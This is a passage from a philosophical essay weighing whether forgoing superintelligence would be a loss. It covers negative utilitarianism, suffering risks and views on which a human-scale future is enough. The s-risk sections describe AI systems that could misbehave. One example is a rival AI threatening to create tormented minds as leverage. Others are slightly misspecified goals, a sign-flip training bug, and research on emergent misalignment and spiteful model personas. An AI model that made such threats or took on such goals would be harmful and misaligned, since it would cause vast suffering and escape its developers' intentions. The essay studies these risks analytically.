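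Reducing Suffering's *Are Happiness and Suffering Symmetric?* prefers a different explanation, on which extreme happiness and extreme suffering are not comparable in strength, but preventing the suffering takes priority. On this view, preventing suffering would still come first even if engineers could create pleasures of any intensity. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* similarly argues that even if the best pleasure were as intense as the worst suffering, the two would not necessarily be equally important.

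### Whether an empty universe is a loss

The next table compares what humanity would lose, on each view, if 10⁵² lives never began. It covers only those lives, not any effects on people who exist anyway.

| View | If every life would be free of suffering | If one life in a million would be torture |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted, with w at 3,650 | Astronomical loss | Astronomical loss |
| Threshold | Astronomical loss | Gain |
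| Happiness has value, but always less than relief from suffering | A loss that any suffering would outweigh | Gain |
| Strong negative utilitarianism, tranquilism or antifrustrationism | No loss | Gain |

Only the last group rejects the charge regardless of what the future would be like. Tranquilists think even ordinary happy lives count slightly against settling the universe, because those lives contain hunger, boredom and other cravings. Defenders of threshold views must also argue that a vast civilisation would include some extreme suffering, which seems likely unless the civilisation were able and willing to abolish it.

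The Center for Reducing Suffering supports the idea that empty space is no loss by pointing to Mars. Many people are horrified by suffering on Earth, but few seem to regard the absence of happiness on Mars as a tragedy. On the total view, every lifeless planet that could hold happy people is a misfortune. The example shows how far the total view departs from common sense, but it is weaker evidence about value, since many people are not horrified by the suffering of wild animals either, and people who put suffering first usually regard that as a blind spot.

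Someone who thinks happiness has no value of its own must also explain why people seek it. Gloor answers that people almost always have some discomfort or craving in the background, and that pleasure feels good because it temporarily removes this discomfort or craving. For example, seeing a friend relieves the wish for their company. Vinding cites a review by the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues, which found that bad events affect people more strongly than good ones and that people know more ways to escape a bad mood than to induce a good one.

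This evidence supports giving suffering more weight, but it doesn't show that good moods are merely the absence of bad ones. An unexpected piece of music can delight someone who wasn't missing it. Gloor could say that the person had an unnoticed craving, but if he can say this about every pleasure, it is hard to know what would count against his view. Knutsson reports that he finds nothing in his own experience, not even major accomplishments, that deserves to be called positive. He concedes that his disagreement with people who describe their experience differently may be fundamental.

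### The world-destruction objection

The most common objection to negative utilitarianism is that it seems to favour destroying the world. If someone could kill everyone painlessly, no one would suffer again, so the strong view appears to make this a duty. R. N. Smart published the argument in English in 1958. Ingemar Hedenius had made it in Swedish three years earlier, against his own view that some evils are too great for any good to counterbalance. In a harsher version, the world has become a paradise where people still feel occasional mild pain, and the strong view still implies that it would be right to destroy that world.

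Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarianism, which gives happiness and suffering equal weight, faces a parallel problem. Suppose someone could painlessly kill everyone on Earth and replace them with genetically modified people or sentient machines whose total welfare would be slightly higher. Traditional utilitarians must say this would be right. They must say the same about killing and replacing everyone in a paradise without suffering, if the replacement would be happier. Dale Jamieson described a replacement argument of this kind in 1984. Knutsson finds that academic writers have barely mentioned it since, though they continue to cite the argument against negative utilitarianism.

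He also thinks the traditional view has more objectionable implications. It can require killing everyone and replacing them with a population that suffers more than we do, if that population's happiness exceeds ours by a larger amount. Negative utilitarians would forbid this. We are also generally more willing to excuse killing that prevents something worse, as when a police officer shoots an attacker, than killing that makes room for happier people.

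Knutsson's reply works against many people who make the curtailed-potential charge, because they rely on the same addition of welfare that permits replacement. If 10⁵² digital minds are worth so much more than eight billion people, the survival of those eight billion matters very little in comparison. But his reply doesn't show that negative utilitarianism is true. Someone who believes that everyone has a right not to be killed can reject both theories.

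Totalists can also accept such a right and use the total view only to rank outcomes. People who put suffering first can do the same, and then neither side has to approve of killing anyone. But part of the objection remains, because on the strong view a painless end to the near-perfect paradise is still better than its continuation, even if no one may bring that end about. If we find this ranking absurd, we have reason to distrust the same view's implication that an empty universe is no loss.

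Weak negative utilitarians avoid the absurdity because they hold that enough happiness can outweigh a few mild pains. Knutsson lists Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist among the philosophers who endorse the world-destruction objection, yet the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* quotes both describing themselves as members of "the negative utilitarian family". They presumably mean a weaker form. On threshold views, the paradise may also continue if its pains are mild, but not if it depends on someone's torture. In Ursula Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas*, which Vinding discusses, a whole city lives happily while one child is kept in misery in a basement. Many readers sympathise with the citizens who leave, but leaving is a much milder response than thinking the city should not exist.

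### Why most holders reject violence

Most people who defend suffering-focused views reject violence, but for different reasons. Some value other things besides reducing suffering. Mayerfeld, for example, thinks death is bad because people need to stay alive to complete their projects and because most of them deeply want to go on living, a wish he thinks we must not thwart if we respect their autonomy. Benatar accepts extinction only if people bring it about by choosing not to have children. In *Exit Duty Generator*, Häyry (2023) bases negative utilitarianism on needs instead of pleasure and pain, so that it no longer requires us to end all sentient life.

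Others give practical reasons that even someone who cares only about suffering can accept. Vinding argues that people must stay alive to reduce suffering effectively. Knutsson adds that people with unusual values have strong reasons to compromise and accommodate what others want, because doing so makes them more likely to achieve their most important aims. In his book, Vinding says that reducing suffering almost certainly requires a firm commitment to non-violence.

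These practical reasons are good, but they depend on the facts. A strict negative utilitarian who relied on them alone would have to admit that killing everyone would be right if it minimised suffering. Knutsson accepts this point in discussing utilitarians who recommend following ordinary moral rules because doing so usually has the best results. The rules may guide their behaviour well, but their theory still implies that the killing would be right in the imagined case. Mayerfeld's reasons avoid this weakness because they give living people a claim not to be killed, whatever the total suffering.

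Humanity could forgo superintelligence and leave distant galaxies empty without killing the people who already exist, so a person can accept every prohibition on violence and still think an unsettled universe is no loss. But people and animals on Earth would go on suffering. If superintelligence would relieve that suffering without spreading more of it elsewhere, even a strict negative utilitarian would have reason to want it.

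## Whether forgoing superintelligence would reduce suffering

Someone who puts preventing suffering first still has to ask which future would contain less of it. Without superintelligence, many of today's diseases would probably continue, and perhaps factory farming too. Humanity might use superintelligence to end both, or might cause more suffering with it than has occurred in Earth's history. Even a small chance of such a disaster can outweigh everything else, so the answer depends heavily on how it could happen and whether it could also happen without superintelligence.

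### S-risks and their kinds

In *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, David Althaus and Lukas Gloor define s-risks, or suffering risks, as risks of events that bring about "suffering in cosmically significant amounts". They judge significance relative to the future suffering that we should expect and could influence. *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Sotala and Gloor, 2017) uses a simpler definition, which requires the suffering to be severe and to vastly exceed all suffering on Earth so far.

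An s-risk can come true in a future that is good on the total view. Althaus and Gloor imagine a future with 10³⁵ happy individuals and 10²⁵ unhappy ones. The happy outnumber the unhappy by ten billion to one, but there are still more than a thousand trillion unhappy individuals for every person alive today. By contrast, Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, does not count factory farming as an s-risk, because an s-risk would have to involve suffering several orders of magnitude greater than today's.

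Baumann sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about.

| Kind | Source of the suffering | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incidental | A side effect of pursuing some other goal | Digital workers feel pain because pain makes them efficient |
| Agential | Someone causes it on purpose | A dictator uses advanced technology to punish enemies without end |
| Natural | No powerful agent is involved | Wild animals suffer on many planets |

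If people carried wildlife to other planets, the resulting suffering would count as incidental because it would follow from a human project. Baumann worries least about natural suffering, since nothing suggests that animal life is common in the universe and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on that scale. He offers his examples as informed guesses and thinks they may cover only a small part of the danger.

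### How superintelligence could lead to vast suffering

A superintelligence might create minds that feel pain and use them as tools, such as worker robots or software assistants. Pain seems to have evolved because it guides behaviour well, and a superintelligence might give its workers something similar for the same reason. Sotala and Gloor add that these workers might feel pain without much joy. According to one psychological hypothesis, negative emotions trigger specific responses such as flight, while positive emotions lead people to play, learn and make friends. A superintelligence that wanted only obedient workers would have more use for the negative ones. It might also simulate people in detail to study their psychology, then delete the simulations.

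It is unclear whether digital minds can suffer. An indifferent superintelligence could produce a great deal of suffering by accident if suffering requires only simple algorithms, but such accidents would be rarer if it requires a particular kind of self-model. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, notes that capable minds that suffer little or not at all may also be easy to design, in which case this kind of disaster is unlikely.

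Conflict between powerful systems could cause suffering even if none of them wanted it. Suppose one AI system cares about suffering and a rival does not. The rival could threaten to create billions of tormented minds unless the first system met its demands, and it might carry out the threat if the first system refused. DiGiovanni compares this to war between rational states, where both sides would have done better to settle but could not agree on terms.

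A third danger comes from AI systems whose goals are almost right. Most possible goals have nothing to do with suffering, so a system with a random goal would be unlikely to try to cause it. But developers who try to teach a system to prevent suffering make suffering important to its decisions, and a small error could then lead the system to cause suffering instead. A similar error happened on a trivial scale when researchers at OpenAI tried to train a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, and a bug made it produce as much of that text as possible.

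A less dramatic error could give too much weight to some other human value. Sotala and Gloor mention that some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because they considered the improper dreams it might cause worse than the pain. A system that learned its values from such people might enforce those values forever.

Finally, a civilisation could cause suffering by seeding other planets with life. If it left the animals to predators, parasites and hunger, it would repeat Earth's history of suffering many times over. DiGiovanni thinks the incentive to do this may be weak, though people who value untouched nature might consider it worthwhile. A detailed simulation of evolution could have the same effect.

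A superintelligence could obey human wishes and still allow suffering on a large scale. Sotala and Gloor imagine that the creators of a superintelligence instruct it to give every living person a planet or galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. If one person in a million used theirs for torture, about eight thousand planets or galaxies would be used that way.

### The argument for forgoing

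These possibilities suggest an argument with three premises.

1. If humanity builds superintelligence, there is a real chance that suffering will far exceed anything in the history of the Earth.
2. If humanity forgoes superintelligence, suffering on that scale is much less likely.
3. The suffering that superintelligence might relieve or prevent is too small to make up for the added risk.

If all three are true, forgoing superintelligence reduces expected suffering. Someone with suffering-focused values could then regard forgoing it as a gain, even if the future with superintelligence would probably be happy.

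Althaus and Gloor support the first premise by arguing that any one of many routes would be enough to cause a disaster. If there were ten independent routes, each with a 1% chance, the chance of at least one disaster would be nearly 10%. They cite psychological research which found that people tend to underestimate the probability that at least one of several events will happen. But the routes to a disaster caused by superintelligence are not independent, since a system that cared about suffering would block most of them at once. And if each route had a chance of one in a million instead of one in a hundred, the total probability would be very small even for a long list of routes.

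There are also general reasons for optimism. Few people want others to suffer, and Sotala and Gloor discuss a suggestion that people who tolerate cruelty are mostly "not evil, just lazy". People keep animals in factory farms because it produces meat cheaply, and they might stop if growing meat from cells became cheaper. Carl Shulman has argued that if future civilisations devote some resources to producing as much pleasure or as much suffering as possible, even a slight preference for kindness could lead to far more pleasure than suffering. But this will not reassure anyone who denies that pleasure can outweigh torture, because such a future could still contain a vast amount of suffering.

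### Suffering in a world without superintelligence

Sotala and Gloor hold that superintelligence could prevent vast suffering as well as cause it. They argue that a superintelligence could prevent almost any outcome if it became a singleton, meaning a single decision-maker at the highest level of world order. If it also cared about suffering, it could stop wars, outlaw torture and protect digital minds wherever they existed. This challenges the second and third premises without appealing to the value of happiness.

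Forgoing superintelligence would leave existing suffering in place. Farmers now kill about 70 billion land animals a year for meat, up from at least 10 billion in the 1970s, and far more animals live in the wild, where hunger, disease and predators are common. People might solve some of these problems with ordinary technology. DiGiovanni suggests if no s-risk comes true, future people may well eliminate most severe suffering anyway, because they will have better tools and may care about more kinds of beings. But he is less sure they will help wild animals.

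A world without superintelligence could also become much worse than today's. Competition might reward people for creating digital workers, and anxious or unhappy workers might be the most productive. The economist Robin Hanson expects that emulated human brains would work most of the time and still be generally happy, but Sotala and Gloor reply that this depends on well-being and profit happening to coincide. They also describe games in which players kill thousands of computer-controlled characters, and ask what would happen if the characters could feel it. None of this obviously requires superintelligence, though engineers might find it hard to emulate brains without its help.

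Émile Torres argued in 2018 that a colonised universe would probably contain an enormous amount of suffering. Torres expected colonies to grow apart in biology, culture and ideology, and to be too far apart for a central government to keep the peace, so each would have reason to fear the others and their weapons. Torres concluded that humanity should delay settling space for as long as possible. Great distances would also make it harder for colonies to attack one another, so distance alone does not imply constant war. But if Torres is right, forgoing superintelligence reduces suffering only if it also keeps humanity out of deep space, and Ord sees no fundamental obstacle to reaching other stars.

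Supporters of forgoing superintelligence can reply that a lasting ban would change the rest of the world too. A government or treaty strong enough to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for millions of years would probably be strong enough to ban suffering digital workers or uncontrolled space settlement. If so, superintelligence should be compared with a world under such a regime, not with today's disorderly competition between states and companies. But a regime that powerful could do terrible things itself. Baumann considers sadistic or psychopathic leaders one of the main dangers, and a global regime that lasted millions of years would give such leaders many chances to take over.

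Many planets may also have animals but no advanced technology, and only a spacefaring civilisation could relieve the suffering there. A crueller civilisation might also settle the space that humans leave empty. DiGiovanni raises both possibilities but warns that settling space to reduce natural suffering would also give humans the means to create more suffering. He thinks it is more reliable to make future people willing to help other planets if they settle space anyway.

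### A comparison with invented numbers

We can see which of these considerations matters most by assigning numbers to them. Let one unit be all the suffering on Earth if present conditions last for as long as the planet stays habitable. Suppose that superintelligence leads to a disaster of M units with probability p, and otherwise ends suffering completely. Without superintelligence, the Earth's one unit continues, and humanity causes a disaster of N units by other means with probability q. Building superintelligence then leads to less expected suffering if

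pM < 1 + qN.

All the figures in the table are invented.

| Assumptions | Expected suffering if humanity builds | Expected suffering if humanity forgoes |
|---|---|---|
| p = 1%, M = 1 million, q = 0 | 10,000 | 1 |
| p = 1%, M = 1 million, q = 2%, N = 1 million | 10,000 | 20,001 |
| p = 1%, M = 100 million, q = 2%, N = 1 million | 1,000,000 | 20,001 |
| p = one in ten million, M = 1 million, q = 0 | 0.1 | 1 |

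In the first row, humanity never causes a disaster without superintelligence, and forgoing superintelligence is better by a factor of 10,000. The second row changes only the chance that people cause an equally large disaster some other way. Once that chance rises above about 1%, building superintelligence becomes better. In the third row, a disaster involving superintelligence is a hundred times as large as any other, which makes forgoing it better again. A difference that large seems possible if superintelligence makes it much easier to settle space and build minds.

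Earth's present suffering hardly affects the comparison in the first three rows. If it were twice as bad, forgoing superintelligence would lead to 2 units instead of 1, or 20,002 instead of 20,001. It decides the comparison only in the last row, where superintelligence is so safe that the expected disaster is smaller than one unit. A disaster of a million units would equal the suffering of a million Earths, which is not very large by cosmic standards because roughly 10²² star systems are within reach.

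Someone who counts only expected suffering therefore has to defend superintelligence by arguing that it would make vast suffering less likely, and listing the diseases it would cure is not enough. An opponent has to do more than describe how superintelligence could go wrong, because the result also depends on q and N. Nobody can estimate any of these quantities with much confidence.

The formula also gives the painless extinction of everyone on Earth the same score as a paradise free of suffering, so on its own it is open to the world-destruction objection.

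### Whether humanity's long-term future is good in expectation

A related debate is over whether reducing the risk of human extinction is good. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay compares efforts to reduce it to buying lottery tickets. A few tickets lead to utopia, some to great happiness mixed with serious suffering, and others to suffering on an unprecedented scale. Buying more tickets is worthwhile only if the expected ratio of happiness to suffering exceeds the weight a person gives to suffering.

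Althaus and Gloor report that some prominent members of the effective altruism movement, which tries to do the most good with limited resources, privately estimated the ratio of future happiness to suffering at a million to one. Althaus and Gloor consider this far too high, because nobody understands the distant future well enough to be so confident, but they do expect more happiness than suffering when both count equally. At Vinding's rate of 3,650 to one, the future would be good in expectation if the ratio were a million to one but bad if it were a thousand to one.

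Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz argued in 2018 that reducing extinction risk has positive expected value, partly because intelligent agents mostly have incentives to pursue goals other than increasing suffering. DiGiovanni, who wrote a critique of their article in 2021, accepts in his guide to s-risks that few agents would want to cause suffering for its own sake. But he argues that they may cause it in pursuit of other goals, and that technology increases how much suffering they can cause. He also grants that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction.

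This debate compares a future that contains humanity's descendants with one that does not. Forgoing superintelligence would be a third option. If it kept humanity on Earth, it would rule out both a cosmic utopia and a cosmic hell, so the possible gain and the possible loss would both be small. Someone who agrees with Brauner and Grosse-Holz would probably count that as a missed opportunity. Someone who expects the bad outcomes of expanding into space to outweigh the good ones could welcome human survival and still prefer that humanity stay on Earth.

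In *Thoughts on AI pause*, Vinding (2024) questions another common assumption, that a future under human control would contain less suffering than one in which AI takes over. He cites the writer Brian Tomasik, who gives only a 52% probability that human-controlled AGI would lead to less expected suffering than uncontrolled AGI. Vinding thinks horrific outcomes under human control deserve roughly as much attention as those under AI control.

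A superintelligence could do far more harm than people without one, but people who control one can use its powers too. The potential for greater harm is therefore a reason to put preventing an AI takeover first only if the alternative is a future in which nobody has a superintelligence. Tomasik compares two futures with AGI, so his estimate can't settle whether to forgo superintelligence. A third future, without AGI, might contain less suffering than either.

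### Halting AI or shaping it

The main organisations that work on s-risks concentrate on changing how AI develops. Taylor and Cook (February 2025) wrote in *2025 Plans* that many promising technical ways to reduce s-risks go through AI companies, government AI Safety Institutes and the wider community of safety researchers, so they planned to build expertise and working relationships with those groups. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes the resulting work and the plans for 2026, and none of the projects it describes aims to halt or slow AI.

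One project studies malicious "personas" in language models. Training a model on examples of bad behaviour in one narrow area can make it behave maliciously in many others. The organisation helped to discover this effect, known as emergent misalignment, and led work on a simple method for preventing it. In unpublished research, it has also examined whether models become spiteful when trained on games in which one player's gain is always another's loss. A spiteful superintelligence would be an obvious source of agential s-risks.

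Another project concerns safe Pareto improvements, which are ways of delegating decisions to AI systems so that every party prefers the result to what would have happened otherwise. For instance, developers might train a system to care about a worthless token as much as it cares about preventing torture. An opponent could then threaten the token instead of threatening torture, with the same effect on negotiations, and nobody would suffer if the opponent carried out the threat. The organisation is drafting policies of this kind to propose to AI companies. It also studies how its projects could backfire.

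The Center for Reducing Suffering, which Baumann and Vinding founded, works more on values and political institutions. In his 2024 post, written in a personal capacity, Vinding says that campaigning for a pause is unlikely to be among the best ways to reduce future suffering. He doesn't oppose it and thinks a reasonable person could favour it. But he is highly uncertain whether any realistic pause would do more good than harm, and he thinks the same effort would probably achieve more if it went directly into preventing the worst outcomes.

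Vinding's argument about effort applies more strongly to a permanent ban than to a pause, because a ban would be harder to achieve. Separately, a pause might give more groups time to build AGI, which could make conflict between their systems more likely. A permanent ban that worked would avoid this risk, because those systems would not exist.

People who try to shape AI often say that it is easier to avoid the worst futures than to create an ideal one. An ideal future requires developers to get many details right, whereas a system that never creates vast suffering could have a much simpler goal. Sotala and Gloor suggest giving AI systems modest fallback goals, which would take over if the main goal failed certain safety tests. They also discuss Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal never to give a system a complete description of human values. Reversing a single sign in a system with such a description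 could make it pursue everything people hate, but the same error would do much less damage in a system without one.

Ordinary safety work is less certain to help. DiGiovanni thinks that better alignment, meaning a closer match between an AI system's goals and what people intend, would prevent some s-risks but could increase others. It would give cruel people more reliable tools, and it could turn a complete failure, which might involve little suffering, into a near miss. The case for waiting is therefore less simple for people concerned with suffering than for people who want only to survive. In Bostrom's timing model, each year of safety research makes a launch better for existing people, but research that turns a complete failure into a near miss might make the launch worse for someone concerned with suffering.

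Cooperation gives people with suffering-focused values another reason not to campaign against a vast future. DiGiovanni describes two groups, one lobbying against space exploration to prevent suffering and the other lobbying for it to build a great civilisation. If the two campaigns cancel out, both groups have wasted their effort. They could instead agree to support exploration with strong protections for digital minds and animals, which many people would want anyway. *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction* describes preventing s-risks as common ground between consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, and people who base ethics on duties or virtue. Althaus and Gloor likewise urge people who want to reduce s-risks to compromise with those who hope for a cosmic future, and point out that other views are often legitimate too.

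The argument for compromise is weaker when opponents of superintelligence already have many allies. People who fear extinction, unemployment or the concentration of power could all support a ban, and someone worried about s-risks would not have to fight them. That person would also have much less reason to accept superintelligence in exchange for protections against vast suffering if AI companies could not guarantee those protections or did not intend to keep their promises.

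A preference for shaping AI does not mean that a world with superintelligence would contain less suffering than a world without it. The Center on Long-Term Risk was trying to raise $400,000 for its work in 2026, and no organisation of that size can stop the global development of AI. If someone is going to build superintelligence anyway, even a person who would rather nobody built it has reason to work on making the result less cruel.

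## Views on which a human-scale life and history are enough

Strict negative utilitarians would leave the galaxies empty, but they would also deny that a billion years of human life on Earth could be good. Other people think such a history would be very good, and enough. They believe a good life consists of things like love, friendship, absorbing work and a place in a decent community, all of which people can have with roughly the bodies and lifespans they have now.

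The sufficiency view, as we will call it, is that past some level, more years, more people or more power add little that matters. A long and just history on Earth would therefore fulfil humanity's potential, even without superintelligence.

### How much is enough

To deny that a plateau is a catastrophe, defenders of sufficiency need only claim that people on it have enough for a good life, and that missing something better need not be a disaster. A gifted pianist who becomes a contented doctor never fulfils her musical potential, but few people would call her life a catastrophe. Defenders don't have to claim that nothing better is possible, which would be hard to believe, since most people with good lives would still welcome ten more healthy years.

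A totalist can agree that everyone on the plateau lives well and still count the 10⁵² missing lives as an enormous loss. To show that the loss is small, a defender of sufficiency has to claim that value levels off. For example, suppose that a history with N good lives has the value

V = 1 − e^(−N/k),

where 1 is the most that any history could be worth and k determines how quickly value approaches that limit. If k is 10¹⁵, a billion good years on Earth, with their 10¹⁶ lives, achieve more than 99.99% of the possible value. If k is 10¹⁷, they achieve less than 10%. A limit on value is therefore not enough to make forgoing superintelligence cheap. We also need a reason to think that value levels off early.

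One could hold that the value of a history depends on whether it contains great friendships, beautiful music and just institutions, not on the number of lives in it, and that repeating these goods across a galaxy adds little. This view needs no formula relating value to the number of lives, but it still needs support. Philosophers' arguments about the length of life, the limits on human power and the future of humanity each address only part of the claim.

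### Whether longer lives would lose their point

In his essay "The Makropulos Case", the philosopher Bernard Williams argued that an endless life would be undesirable. His example was Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek who has reached the age of 342 by taking an immortality serum. She is bored, cold and indifferent to everything. She refuses to take the serum again, and dies.

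Williams's argument depends on what he called categorical desires, which give a person a reason to go on living. A wish to finish a novel or see a child grow up is categorical. A wish for a painless old age is not, because it only matters to someone who is going to be alive anyway. Williams thought that anyone who lived forever would face one of two outcomes:

- **The life loses its point.** If her character stays the same, she eventually satisfies all her categorical desires and has nothing left to live for.
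- **The life loses its owner.** If she keeps acquiring new desires, she may become so different that the person she is today has no reason to care about that future.

John Martin Fischer replied in a 1994 article that Williams overlooks repeatable pleasures. Some pleasures run out, such as the satisfaction of climbing a particular mountain to prove that one can, but we can enjoy others, such as good food or a favourite piece of music, again and again if we leave enough time in between. Fischer sees no reason why someone could not enjoy a suitable mix of repeatable pleasures forever. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) gives the example of a scientist who wants to discover how the universe works and may never finish. Other philosophers have said the same of the desires for love, friendship and self-improvement.

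The worry about losing oneself also seems exaggerated. A ten-year-old may have no interest in what she will care about at sixty, but she does not have to see growing up as a kind of death.

The philosopher A. G. Gorman interprets Williams in a way that avoids some common objections, but concludes that even the best version of Williams's argument supports only the weaker claim that some people with an unusual psychology might enjoy living forever, but nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. This matters less if people can change their minds, as Elina does when she stops taking the serum, because a person who could stop a treatment would risk much less by starting it.

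According to the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler objects that Williams's examples are not really about immortality. If they are persuasive, they apply much more widely, because a person can run out of reasons to live at fifty. The problem would then be a lack of purposes, which may or may not come with a very long life.

Even if Williams is right, he gives little support to the idea that eighty years are enough. If everyone grew weary at 342, as Elina did, people would still gain more than 250 years over a normal life. And on Bostrom's assumptions about medicine after superintelligence, people would live for 1,400 years on average rather than forever.

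### Whether human values need limits

In *The Therapy of Desire* (1994), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed an argument from the Roman poet Lucretius, who compared life to a banquet that ends at a natural point. She argued that our values depend on the limited time in which we live, so that removing all limits, and mortality in particular, would bring about "the death of value as we know it". Fischer (1999), in *Contribution on Martha Nussbaum's The Therapy of Desire*, discusses several of her examples:

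- **Courage** is a way of acting in the face of death.
- **Moderation** is control of the appetites by a being whom excess can make ill and eventually kill.
- **Justice and generosity** concern resources such as food, which people need to stay alive.
- **Family and political life** would become more optional and playful, as among Homer's gods, if children did not need parents to survive and citizens did not need a city.

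She also thought that people pursue many activities so intensely because they know they cannot choose them again indefinitely.

Fischer replies to Nussbaum that people who could not die might still suffer terrible pain, disfigurement or separation from those they love, and could face these dangers bravely. Children would still need protection from injury, and a failed marriage would still hurt, perhaps for much longer. He also jokes that an immortal philosopher might be humiliated at a conference for having lived so long and published only one paper in a leading journal. He claims only that the values of immortal people might be recognisably like ours, not that he has refuted Nussbaum.

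The risk of harm may be enough for many of these virtues. *Moral Luck and the Fragility of the Good Life*, in First Things, quotes a passage on Aristotle that also connects virtue with vulnerability. But in that passage courage requires a risk of death "or of serious damage", which would allow an immortal who could be seriously harmed to be brave.

Nussbaum's argument is strongest against a future without danger or scarcity, where nobody depends on anyone else. It is much weaker against better medicine. People who lived for 1,400 years could still die in accidents, raise vulnerable children and disagree about how to share resources. Her argument works against superintelligence only if one expects superintelligence to remove nearly all the conditions in which people need one another.

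She also found merit in Lucretius's point that the world would become overcrowded if people kept being born and nobody died. Fischer replies that humanity might settle space or find new resources. But on an Earth with a fixed population, longer lives would leave room for far fewer children. A population of eight billion needs about 110 million births a year to stay steady if life expectancy is 73 years, but fewer than six million if it is 1,400 years. Someone who values a community in which each generation hands the world on to the next might reasonably prefer shorter lives and more children, although this would do little to console someone who is dying.

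### Continuing without expanding

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), Scheffler asks how much our values depend on other people living after we die. He imagines someone who knows that she will live a normal lifespan and that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after her death. In another case, everyone has become infertile, so nobody dies early but no one else will be born. Scheffler thinks many people in these situations would lose interest in what they now find worthwhile. Cancer research might seem pointless if a cure would come too late to help anyone, and people might even find less meaning in art.

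If he is right, humanity's survival matters a great deal to people who will not live to see it. But survival doesn't require expansion. For their work to have a point, the researcher needs future patients and the composer needs listeners, and a continuing population on Earth can supply both without growing to 10⁵² people across the universe.

Our present values also don't seem to depend on humanity lasting forever. Most people know that the Earth will eventually become uninhabitable, but this rarely stops them from taking on projects such as writing a novel. A distant end appears to threaten these values much less than an imminent one.

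This is evidence about what living people need to value their own lives. It can't show that a larger civilisation would add little, because such a civilisation might create new things to value. But it weakens one source of support for the curtailed-potential charge, because Scheffler, like Frick, can explain why people dread the end of humanity without supposing that they also want humanity to fill the galaxy.

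### Keeping what already has value

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends a bias in favour of keeping valuable things, even when we could replace them with more valuable ones. Suppose we could dissolve a fine old painting and use the pigments to make a slightly better one. If only the amount of value in the world mattered, we should do it.

Cohen thinks we can also value something as the particular thing it is, or because of its special relation to us. He adds, more briefly, that people must accept some things as given. He thinks conservatives give up some value to keep valuable things. He can therefore admit that forgoing superintelligence loses something and still think we have reason to accept the loss.

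Cohen's principle gives us a reason not to replace humans with happier digital minds, but a much weaker reason not to add such minds elsewhere. If they settled distant galaxies and left the Earth alone, they would not replace anything that people now cherish. To oppose this on Cohen's grounds, one has to argue that superintelligence would also transform or displace human life on Earth.

Cohen's bias is also not absolute, according to the review of *Finding Oneself in the Other* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Harry (2007), in *The Truth in Conservatism*, quotes an earlier version of the paper in which Cohen declined to say how far our practice should honour the principle when it conflicts with others. The bias could justify keeping a painting when the replacement would be slightly better, but even a strong bias may not be enough if the alternative is worth 10³⁶ times as much, as on Bostrom's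 largest estimate. Someone who relies on Cohen therefore probably also has to reject the total view's way of measuring the alternative.

Philosophers disagree about what explains the principle, and how far it extends depends on the explanation. In *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, Sass (2021) argues that people who judge acts by their results can explain many of Cohen's cases by treating historical significance as a source of value. A history that humans made would then be worth more than a similar one designed by machines, but other values could still outweigh the difference.

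Quigley's *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* (2024) argues that we become attached to the things that make up our lives, and that breaking these attachments is painful. This explains why people alive now might want to preserve the human world. It explains less over a thousand years, since people born after a great change would presumably become attached to the world they grew up in.

In *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, Nebel (2021) favours what he calls object-affecting conservatism, which, like person-affecting ethics, focuses on what happens to things that already exist. This view could give us a reason to preserve human communities and traditions whether or not anyone would miss them.

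### The human condition of 2010

In January 2024, a writer who signs as H.F. asked on the Effective Altruism Forum why we can't accept the human condition as it existed in 2010. H.F. described a future in which humans remain the dominant intelligent species on land for more than ten thousand years. Nobody develops AGI, or governments ban or limit it, and narrow AI advances little. Nobody uploads a mind or extends life beyond modest medical gains, so everyone dies within about a hundred years of birth. H.F. asked readers to ignore whether anyone could stop AI and consider only whether this future would be acceptable.

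One commenter answered that such a world would not be terrible, apart from the suffering of farmed and wild animals, but that a world with the missing technologies would be much better. Another cited a table estimating how many lives the future could hold, and noted that only the four smallest estimates would apply if people went on living as they did in 2010. H.F. replied that even those numbers are vast, and that value depends on the quality of life, not on how long people live or how many there are.

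That reply states the sufficiency view, but H.F. also relied on considerations that fit poorly with it. One was that smaller populations are better because they contain less suffering. By that reasoning, ten thousand years of human life would be worse than none. When a commenter pressed H.F. on this, H.F. thought the moral calculation favoured an empty universe even over a utopia that was perfect except for one second of a mild headache.

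H.F. also argued from risk, preferring the certain collapse of civilisation to a more than 5% chance that AGI would cause extinction. This reason for avoiding superintelligence would disappear if superintelligence became safe. To test the sufficiency view, we have to suppose that humanity could build superintelligence safely and ask whether the world of 2010 would still be enough. Many people who would choose that world over a gamble with extinction might still give it up for a safe cure for cancer.

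In a note added to the question on 15 January 2024, H.F. wrote that permanently halting technological progress no longer seemed realistic, and doubted that even a long pause in AI development was feasible. But H.F. had asked readers to leave feasibility aside, and a person can think a future would be good enough while expecting that humanity will not choose it.

### Keeping AI as a tool

The world H.F. described gives up far more than superintelligence. In the essay *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2023, last revised March 2025) proposes giving up less. He wants governments to "close the gates" to AI that is autonomous, general-purpose and smarter than humans, and especially to superintelligence. Developers would instead build powerful, trustworthy tools for uses such as medicine and scientific research.

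Aguirre compares this with the limits that societies already place on nuclear technology, space weapons and the bioengineering of humans. These limits show that governments can restrict a technology without giving up the related science. They give less reason to expect that a restriction will be permanent, since several states still have nuclear weapons.

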